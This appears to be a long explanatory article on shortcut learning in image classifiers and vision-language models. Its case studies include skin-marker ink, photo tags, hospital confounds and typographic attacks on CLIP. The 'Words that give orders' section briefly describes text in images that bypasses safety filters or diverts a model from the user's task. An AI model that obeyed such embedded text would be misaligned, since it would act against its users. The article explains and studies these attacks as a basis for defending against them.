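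Those vision-language models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on images that combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, while four models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families did so between 42% and 60% of the time. Asking the models to attend to coarse structure raised this to between 57% and 68%. Coarse structure isn't quite the same as shape, since fine detail includes sharp outlines, and what people see in such images depends on how large the images appear. But as in the older results, the models gave more weight to small details than people did.

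Other recent results vary, in a way that fits the idea that training matters. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still mostly relied on texture when tested on a new set of mixed images, and that adding language to the training moved them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that in several of the recent transformers it tested, the internal values distinguished an object from its background just as well when the textures were randomised.

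### Texture, local detail or both

Both descriptions fit a standard ImageNet-trained convolutional network, but under different tests. When a picture combines the shape of one object with a lot of another's texture, the network usually goes by texture, while people go by shape. When ordinary photographs lose their small-scale structure, the network's accuracy collapses, while people's falls by a quarter. The two findings overlap because a "bottle texture" is made up of many small bottles, and what Burgert and colleagues call local shape may be a patch of about 30 pixels. In both tests, the network relies heavily on small details and less on how they are arranged.

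Ordinary convolutional networks contain shape information that they hardly use, and training them on different images makes them use it, so the stronger claim that they can't use shape is wrong. The exact figures of 22% and 96% also deserve less trust than they usually get, because a white background triples the 22% and illegible textures may have inflated the 96%.

People do not need the overall shape to recognize an object. They kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, presumably because one piece with a dog's face is enough. People seem able to use whatever cue remains, and the standard network is much worse at that.

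### An outline that stays intact

The stickers changed the stop sign's surface but not its octagonal outline. The octagon is nearly enough for a person to identify the sign, but a network that adds up small details gets evidence of the outline from only a few patches along the edge, which the patches inside can outweigh. Suppose such a network divides the sign into 100 patches. Twelve along the outline each add 2 points for "stop", 20 under the stickers each add 3 points for "speed limit", and the rest are neutral. The totals are 24 for "stop" and 60 for "speed limit", so the network classifies the sign as a speed limit sign.

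It is uncertain whether the attacked classifiers worked this way. They learned from road signs, which have simple and informative outlines, and nobody measured their shape bias. An easy test would have been to compare their "stop" scores for a red octagon without letters and a red rectangle with the word "STOP". A higher score for the rectangle would have shown that the outline had little influence.

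A classifier with a strong shape bias would probably resist stickers that only imitate the surface of another sign. But Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers for the network they attacked. Against a classifier that relied on outlines, the same method could place stickers near the edge of the sign, where a dark rectangle might keep the network from detecting one of the eight corners that a person would still see.

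## Pen marks, photo tags and backgrounds that decide the answer

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to mislead a network, but a mark can also change a classifier's answer by accident. Surgeons, for example, mark skin with gentian violet ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, found that this ink greatly increased a skin-cancer classifier's false alarms.

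### Ink next to a mole

The classifier was a convolutional network approved as a medical device for the European market. It had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin growths and their diagnoses. Winkler and colleagues chose 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, which are dangerous skin cancers. They took images of each growth with and without ink, then cropped the images to the growth to remove the ink.

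The table shows how many the network flagged as melanoma, calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
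| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms. The moles were the same in both sets of images, so differences between moles can't explain the increase. The one extra melanoma could easily be due to chance.

The AUC fell much less than the false alarms rose, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles. The ink seems to have raised the scores of both, which pushed many harmless moles over the alarm threshold. Raising the threshold would fix much of this if every image had ink, but in a clinic where only some do, it would miss melanomas without ink.

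Cropping out the ink led to fewer false alarms than photographing clean skin (3 compared with 17), so cropping must have changed something else too. It may have removed other distractions or made the mole fill more of the image. Comparing inked skin with clean skin is the better measure of the ink's effect.

The group made heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the score. They measured influence by how much a small change to each pixel would change the score, and the maps highlighted the ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest one possible cause, that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. This is plausible, since doctors have more reason to mark a suspicious mole than a harmless one.

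### A tag in the corner of horse photographs

In another case, researchers found the mark in the training data. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the edge patterns in eight overlapping areas of a photograph and computes a weighted sum. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object.

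Both classifiers did well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above those without, was 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. These scores gave no sign that the two worked differently.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heat maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for "horse" and divides it among the values in the previous layer, according to how much each contributed:

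relevance passed to an input = relevance of the unit × (contribution of the input / sum of all contributions)

If a unit has a relevance of 2.0 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score. These maps therefore show how much each pixel contributed to the score, whereas Winkler and colleagues' maps show which pixels could change it.

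The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. When the researchers went through the collection, they found that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such tags and that the tags were distinctive of horses, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

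A heat map only suggests a cause, so the researchers tested it by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse, but when they added the tag, it labelled the picture "horse". These edits to single photographs show that the tag could decide the answer, but not how often it did.

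The other four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have used something else for them. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts heat maps into groups, and it found four ways the classifier recognised a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other things found at riding events, and two on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. A classifier can therefore rely on a mark that most images of an object lack, as long as nearly all the images with the mark show that object.

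The same program found a flaw in the deep network that people had missed when looking through its heat maps. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence for "aeroplane". Filling the gaps differently strongly affected its answers.

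The comparison doesn't show that deep networks are better at ignoring tags. This network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has classes such as zebra and sorrel horse. Its final training also used the 2012 edition of the collection, so it may have had less opportunity to learn the tag.

The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans had learned to watch people's faces and could not answer without seeing the questioner, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

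### X-rays from different hospitals

A tag is easy to remove once it is found, but some irrelevant cues are spread over the whole image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

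A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The combined figure was high partly because the network could tell the two institutions apart. Its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, so the lower Indiana figure doesn't by itself show a failure to cope with a new hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

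A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same clues. To test whether networks use differences between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

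| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to do at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the improvement at the training hospitals is clear and occurs whichever of them had the higher rate of pneumonia.

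### Animals in new places

Backgrounds can have a similar effect. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an often-repeated example, though it consists of only three photographs of cows, labelled by a commercial tagging service. The service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for the photograph taken on a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the two taken by the sea.

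Their main experiment used photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal passes. They trained an ImageNet network on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at the same locations and at nine new ones. It misidentified 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

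When Beery and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than twice as high. Some background remains in a crop, and lighting and camera type also differ between locations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Researchers still use these photographs for this kind of test, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which describes a model for recognising wildlife in new regions.

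### Why training favours the mark

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues describe all these errors as shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on standard tests but fails under other conditions because it relies on something other than the object. Whether a network learns a shortcut depends partly on how quickly the irrelevant cue reduces the training loss.

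Suppose there are two equally common labels and a mark matches the correct one in 90% of training images. An untrained network gives each label a confidence of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.69. A network that has learned only the mark does best with a confidence of 0.9 in the label that the mark suggests. Its average loss is then:

0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33

More than half of the loss is gone before the network has learned anything about the object. If the mark is also easier to detect than the object, the network will learn the mark first.

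This makes the network learn the object more slowly. During training, the push on a score is the difference between confidence and target, which starts at 0.5 for every image. Once the network uses the mark, the difference is 0.1 for the images where the mark is right and 0.9 for the rest, an average of 0.18. The push towards any feature that identifies the object is therefore about a third as strong as before. If the mark were right 99% of the time, the push would be about a twenty-fifth as strong.

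LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that training can make a small network favor a shortcut over the correct rule. The correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input matches the label most of the time. In a simulation with 100 inputs, where the third input matched the label in 90% of cases, the weights for that input grew exponentially, while those for the correct rule stayed small.

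Their proof covers cues whose exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. The network's accuracy then approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the cue were absent. For a fixed share of exceptions, such as 10%, they have only preliminary evidence. It suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule too but doesn't forget the cue. This fits the calculation above, where the remaining push is weak but not zero.

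### Early and late in training

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate low digits from high ones when the digits' colour was also a clue. The networks learned colour early, and the digit itself became the main clue only later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the label. Noise may hide a digit's thin strokes more than its colour.

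If the easy cue gains its advantage early in training, making it useless at the start might help. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph. They varied how often the texture matched the object during early training, then continued training on images where the texture was a very reliable cue. Each test image combined an object with the texture of another class. The table gives the average for two convolutional networks.

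| Texture matched early on | Object named, before further training | Texture named, before further training | Object named, after one pass | Texture named, after one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |

Early training on an unreliable texture reduced the networks' reliance on it, but one pass through the new images removed most of the benefit. After 48 passes, every network relied on texture alone. Early training therefore matters less than the LaBonte and Muthukumar result might suggest, at least when later data contain a nearly perfect shortcut.

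Park and colleagues also trained only a final classifier on features from large pretrained networks, including vision transformers. When texture matched the class in every training image, this classifier correctly labeled all the test images with matching textures but only 11.4% of those with conflicting textures. Good features therefore don't prevent a classifier from learning a shortcut if the shortcut works on its training data.

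### When texture is the right cue

These textures were shortcuts because the task was to name the object. In other tasks, such as classifying fabrics, types of ground or tissue under a microscope, the classifier should use texture. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. They split each image into components, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to fine detail, and measured how much accuracy depended on each.

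The networks relied mostly on a few of the coarsest components, which contain things like background shading and camera effects. When Şirin and colleagues removed these from the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with added fog or similar changes. On CIFAR-10, where the objects have recognisable shapes, accuracy on ordinary images rose by only 0.6%.

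This is almost the reverse of the cat with elephant skin, where the network gave too much weight to fine detail. A preference for whatever is easiest to learn from the training images could explain both results, but a general preference for texture can't. However, it is hard to define "easy" without first seeing what a network learns. Large pretrained models sometimes relied on the coarse components too, so the problem isn't limited to small networks trained from scratch.

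### How a shortcut passes the test

Researchers usually set aside a random part of a collection for testing, so any mark that predicts the label in training also predicts it in the test. In a made-up example with 500 photographs of horses and 500 of cars, the classifier ignores the animals and vehicles and answers "horse" if it detects a tag and "car" if it doesn't.

| Test set | Horses with a tag | Cars with a tag | Horses correct | Cars correct | Accuracy |
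| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as the training images | 450 | 50 | 450 | 450 | 90% |
| Tags removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| Tags moved to the other class | 50 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 10% |

A classifier that really recognised 90% of horses and cars would also score 90% on the first test, but it would keep that score on the other two. Using more test photographs from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the 90% score, but it wouldn't help tell the two classifiers apart.

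All 100 errors in the first test set are horses without a tag or cars with one, which is some evidence of the shortcut. To notice this, somebody would have to suspect the tag and count the errors separately for photos with and without it. Even that would not help if every horse had a tag and no car did.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend tests that differ systematically from the training data and still have a clear right answer. The Indiana X-rays and the new camera locations are tests of this kind. Editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, gives clearer evidence about the cause, but researchers first need to know what to edit. Heat maps can help them find the cue when it is in one place. They would help less with the X-rays, where most of the image could be used to identify the hospital.

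### People use context too

Surroundings can help identify an object. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people also recognise objects faster in places where they expect them. Beery and colleagues say that when biologists cannot identify an animal in a dark or blurred camera-trap photograph, they often look at a clearer one from the same sequence. Species also vary between locations, so the background is evidence of which animal is in the photograph.

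Ink next to a mole can also be evidence, since a dermatologist who sees it might reasonably infer that a colleague was worried. But the dermatologist knows the ink reflects the colleague's opinion and can disregard it when asked for an independent judgement. The classifier was trained only on images and diagnoses, which don't distinguish properties of the mole from properties of its history.

People also tend to use context as a supplement. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing it affects their answers much less than a network's. A person may take slightly longer to recognise a cow on a beach, but will still call it a cow if they can see it clearly. The same person might well guess wrong about a dark shape in the distance because of its surroundings.

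The difference between machines and people here is one of degree, and animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. The studies of pen marks, photo tags, X-rays and camera traps did not test people on the same images under the same conditions, so they don't measure the size of the difference.

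### Why the stickers are a different case

The horse tag, the hospital and probably the ink predicted the label in the training images. There is no evidence that the stickers on the stop sign did. Eykholt and colleagues did not report any speed-limit signs with such stickers in the training data.

The stickers might still have worked through a shortcut indirectly, if the rectangles resembled the black and white lettering of speed-limit signs. In that case, the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied would be a closer parallel than the horse tag.

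The remedies differ as well. Researchers can crop out the ink, delete the tag or balance the number of sick patients from each hospital, then train the network again. With the stop sign, the training photographs may have contained no stickers to delete.

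## An apple labelled "iPod", and models that read

Some marks mislead a model because it can read them. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) labelled everyday objects with the wrong names and showed photographs of them to CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to captions. When they attached a handwritten "iPod" label to a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, called this a typographic attack and noted that it takes only pen and paper. Eykholt and colleagues, by contrast, had needed a network's weights and a long search to design their stickers.

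### How the caption "iPod" wins

The representations that CLIP compares are lists of numbers, all of the same length. To choose a caption, it measures how closely each caption's list points in the same direction as the photograph's:

similarity = sum of (image number × caption number) / (size of image list × size of caption list)

The size of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant, then applies softmax to turn them into confidences.

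Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this made-up example uses two. The first responds to fruit and the second to gadgets, so the caption "apple" is (1, 0) and the caption "iPod" is (0, 1). The constant is 10.

| Photograph | Fruit | Gadget | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Confidence in "iPod" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
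| Apple with a note | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The fruit number stays at 0.9 when the note is added, but the similarity to "apple" falls because the larger gadget number increases the size of the list. The evidence for an iPod is now stronger than the evidence for an apple.

CLIP's training makes a written word count as evidence for the thing it names. Many photographs on the internet contain words, for example on shop signs or packaging, and the accompanying text often repeats them. A photograph of loaves of bread and one of a sign that reads "bakery" can have similar captions, so training pushes both photographs towards the same representation. For a photograph of a box of jasmine tea, reading the label is probably the easiest way to find the right caption. Photographs of apples with the wrong name on them are rare, so training hardly ever penalises a network for treating a written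 name as the thing it names.

The languages that CLIP can read fit this explanation. OpenAI had filtered the training text to English. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP responded to the meaning of English words and of some words in related alphabets, such as "merci" and "danke". It could also recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script, but they found no word in those scripts whose meaning it had learned.

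### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a word

Goh and colleagues looked for the cause in single units, the individual values that a layer computes. In a late layer of one CLIP model, they found a unit that responded to photographs of spiders, photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". They compared it with a face-detecting unit in Inception v1, an older convolutional network. That unit responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

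"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compared the Spider-Man unit with cells in the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. The unit and the cell respond to strikingly similar ranges of pictures, but a brain could combine a face with a name in quite a different way from the model.

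Such units were common in CLIP. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from one layer and could interpret 76% of them. One responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another responded to piggy banks and to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign.

If these units influence the answer, text that activates them should change it. Goh and colleagues tested this by writing a short text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target became the top label when it hadn't been before. The table shows four of their attacks.

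| Text in the picture | Target label | Pixels changed | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

"Meow" and "$$$" are not the names of the target labels, so the effect must depend on what the text is associated with. The researchers got these answers from a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal values, without any captions. The writing had therefore changed CLIP's representation of the image before any comparison with a caption.

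Goh and colleagues chose texts that activated suitable units or had worked well in a search through the label names, so these success rates don't apply to writing in general. The model's initial confidence also matters. CLIP gave one photograph of a chihuahua only 17.5% confidence for "Chihuahua" and 14.3% for "Miniature Pinscher". With "pizza" written on the photograph eight times, it gave "pizza" 83.7%.

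Reading interferes with people's answers as well. In the Stroop effect, first described in 1935, people are slower and make more errors when naming the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes asking CLIP to name the colour in the same kind of picture. CLIP cannot take longer over a harder picture, and its error rate was very high. Both people and CLIP have trouble ignoring the word, but people can usually do so if they have time.

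### Better captions

The apple experiment also limited the possible answers, and neither "apple" nor "iPod" fully describes an apple with a note on it. Soon after the study appeared, people tried more detailed captions and found that these errors became much rarer, so CLIP's representation must contain more about the scene than its wrong answer suggests.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) describes a method that leaves CLIP unchanged and uses training to find an artificial word to add to the beginning of every caption. Ordinary CLIP classified 61.6% of photographs correctly on average across ten collections, but only 34.6% when they had wrong names typed on them. With the artificial word, these figures became 60.5% and 44.1%, so the method recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. It improved accuracy considerably on photographs of objects with real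 written labels, from 46.8% to 63.1%, though these photographs show different objects and so the scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

### Switching off the parts that carry the word

A unit that responds to the word "spider" shows that a network has read the word, but not how that information reached the unit. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this route in five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, a family of models trained like CLIP.

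Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads. Each head computes how much weight to give each patch of the image and copies a weighted mixture of the patches' information to another position. One extra position, separate from the patches, collects a summary of the whole image, which becomes the representation that the model compares with captions. Information about a written word therefore has to move from the word's patches into this summary to affect the comparison.

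To see when this happens, Hufe and colleagues typed a wrong label onto photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. For every layer, they trained one simple classifier to identify the object from the summary and another to identify the written word. Information about the object increased gradually across the layers. Information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network, then rose sharply. At the last layer, the classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

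They then looked for heads that could be responsible. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained very little, and scored each head by the share of its attention that went there:

score of a head = sum over photographs of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few, all in the second half of the network, had very high scores. The word became easy to identify only after the layers that contained those heads.

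The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also responded to text in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hufe and colleagues looked at the photographs that activated it strongly and found watermarks and copyright tags, much like the tag on the horse photographs.

So far this is only a correlation. The heads might attend to the text while other parts of the network carry the word to the answer. To test this, Hufe and colleagues changed how much attention these heads gave to the summary position, where they would pick up nothing from the patches. Raising this share reduced the effect of wrong labels on the answer, and lowering it increased the effect. The photographs and the rest of the network stayed the same, so the heads' attention must have caused the difference.

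Hufe and colleagues also muted heads completely by setting their contribution to the summary to zero. They went down the list from the highest score and kept a head muted only if this improved accuracy on the mislabelled photographs. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a percentage point, or after skipping ten heads in a row. For comparison, they blurred the writing in the picture without changing the network. The last two columns give results on a separate test in which the models had to match pictures of single words to a short list. All accuracies are percentages.

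| Model | Heads muted | Mislabelled photographs | With heads muted | With the label blurred instead | Words read | Words read with heads muted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
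| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

On photographs without labels, accuracy was between 74% and 85%, and muting the heads changed it by less than one percentage point. Muting removed much of the harm from wrong labels and some of the ability to read, but barely affected object recognition. This would be expected if these heads mainly carry information about writing.

The blurred labels are a control that the stop sign experiment lacked, because they hide about as much of the object as readable labels but contain no readable word. ViT-B classified 74.4% of photographs correctly without a label, 68.5% with a blurred one and 46.9% with a readable one, so the word caused most of the loss and the covered area only a little. Muting the heads improved accuracy by 67% to 92% as much as blurring the labels did.

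Some of that improvement could be luck, because Hufe and colleagues had selected the heads by their effect on mislabelled photographs. But muting the same heads also improved accuracy on three collections of photographs with handwritten notes that were not used in the selection. On the largest, with 1,000 photographs, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. Muting the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers would still have been a useful comparison. The muted models can still read many words, so they can't rely on these heads alone to read.

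The finding has a medical use. Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to images of skin growths, and the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma classifier fell from 84.1% to 62.1% on one collection. Muting heads raised it to 81.4%. The drawback is the same, since a clinic that wanted the model to read notes on the images could not use the muted version.

A later paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), suggests that these heads respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. It ranks heads by how strongly they respond to real words and to scrambled letters. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.79 in two comparisons. The meaning may therefore come from later parts of the network, such as the units that Goh and colleagues found. The paper's tests left out handwriting, very faint text and strongly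 distorted text, and an attacker might use any of these to get around the muted heads.

### What the note is evidence of

Anyone who reads the note on the apple can guess CLIP's wrong answer. People can also clearly see the black and white rectangles on the stop sign, but they see no connection between the rectangles and a speed limit, so they couldn't have guessed that a network would answer "Speed Limit 45".

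People and CLIP both detect the apple and the word on it, but a person takes the word as evidence that somebody has written a note, perhaps as a joke, while CLIP takes it as evidence of an iPod. Relying on writing in this way is reasonable, since most labels are accurate, and people do it too. Someone who can't tell salt from sugar by looking will trust the label on the jar. But people can see that an apple is an apple, and they know that anyone can write anything on a note. CLIP is trained to find the right caption for an image, which seldom requires it to work out whether a word describes the object it is attached to.

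Goh and colleagues point out that these attacks work only on models with units that respond to both pictures and text. A classifier that cannot read might misclassify the apple because the note covers it, but it would have no particular reason to answer "iPod". CLIP makes this error because it can read, an ability that people share and most earlier image classifiers lacked.

### Words that give orders

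Many newer vision-language models write answers instead of choosing a caption. Some contain CLIP's image network, but muting its heads may help them less, because Hufe and colleagues only stopped the heads from writing to the summary position. Models such as LLaVA also use the values at the individual patches, where the word is still present.

These models can also follow written instructions, so text can mislead them in another way. Hufe and colleagues cite research in which text in an image lowered the accuracy of vision-language models, bypassed their safety filters or diverted them from the user's task to a different one. The model then interprets the picture correctly but treats words in it as if they came from the user.

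A car or robot controlled by such a model could make the same error with the text on a sign. It couldn't ignore all writing, because a driver has to obey the word "STOP". People decide which words to obey by considering who put them there and whom they address. A driver obeys an official road sign but not a slogan on a T-shirt, and a warehouse worker knows that "push" on a door is not an order to push everything. A rule about the appearance of text would not be enough to teach a model this, and it would need examples in which the same words matter in one place but not in another.

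### A dog with five legs

Vision-language models can also give too little weight to what is in the picture. A model asked how many legs a pictured dog has can answer "four" without using the image, because nearly all dogs have four. Correct answers about ordinary dogs are therefore weak evidence that the model can count legs.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test that separates counting from prior knowledge. The researchers generated pictures of 23 kinds of bird and 68 kinds of mammal, each with one extra leg, and asked models to count the legs. They made every picture in three sizes, 273 images in all, to check whether a lack of detail caused wrong answers. Another version of the study is subtitled "Counting legs of an animal is surprisingly hard". Later work includes *CounterCount* (2026), which examines the same bias towards prior knowledge when models count the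 parts of things.

Relying on prior knowledge is often sensible. The standard rule for combining it with new evidence is:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

Suppose the odds that a dog in a picture has four legs rather than five are 10,000 to 1, and the evidence from a quick look favours five by 100 to 1. The odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of four. That would be the right conclusion for an ordinary photograph, where an apparent fifth leg probably belongs to another dog. But if checking each leg separately strengthens the evidence for five to 1,000,000 to 1, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of five.

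A person might well miss the extra leg in a picture shown for 200 milliseconds. Someone who has to count the legs would normally look at them one by one, which usually provides enough evidence to overrule their knowledge that dogs have four. A model that answers "four" may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or may have detected it but given it too little weight. To find out which, researchers could train a simple classifier on the model's internal values, as Hufe and colleagues did with written words, and test whether it can distinguish the altered animals from normal ones.

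### Humanity's First Exam

The models in the leg-counting study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are better at simple questions about pictures, though not perfectly reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

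The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that may change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues measured accuracy on single tries and also the share of families in which a model gets all four questions right on all four tries. The second score is much stricter, because one wrong answer out of 16 fails the family.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a strict score of 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models had 18.6%.

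Some of this drop is just arithmetic. If a model had a 97.8% chance of being right each time and its errors were spread randomly, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families, and it seems to be reliable on the rest. But each of the top five models could solve every family at least some of the time.

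Most of the remaining errors involve vision, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors about position, direction or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. The exam has more questions with images (316) than without (228), but even so, these figures imply that questions with images led to wrong answers about twice as often as those with text alone.

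Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the 96% to 98% of the best models. The raters did not answer all four variants four times each, so they have no strict score to compare with the 85.8%, and the exam doesn't measure the gap between machines and people. If people had a 90.8% chance of being right each time and their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Their errors surely aren't random, and a person paid to be careful might do far better, but only a test could establish how consistent people are.

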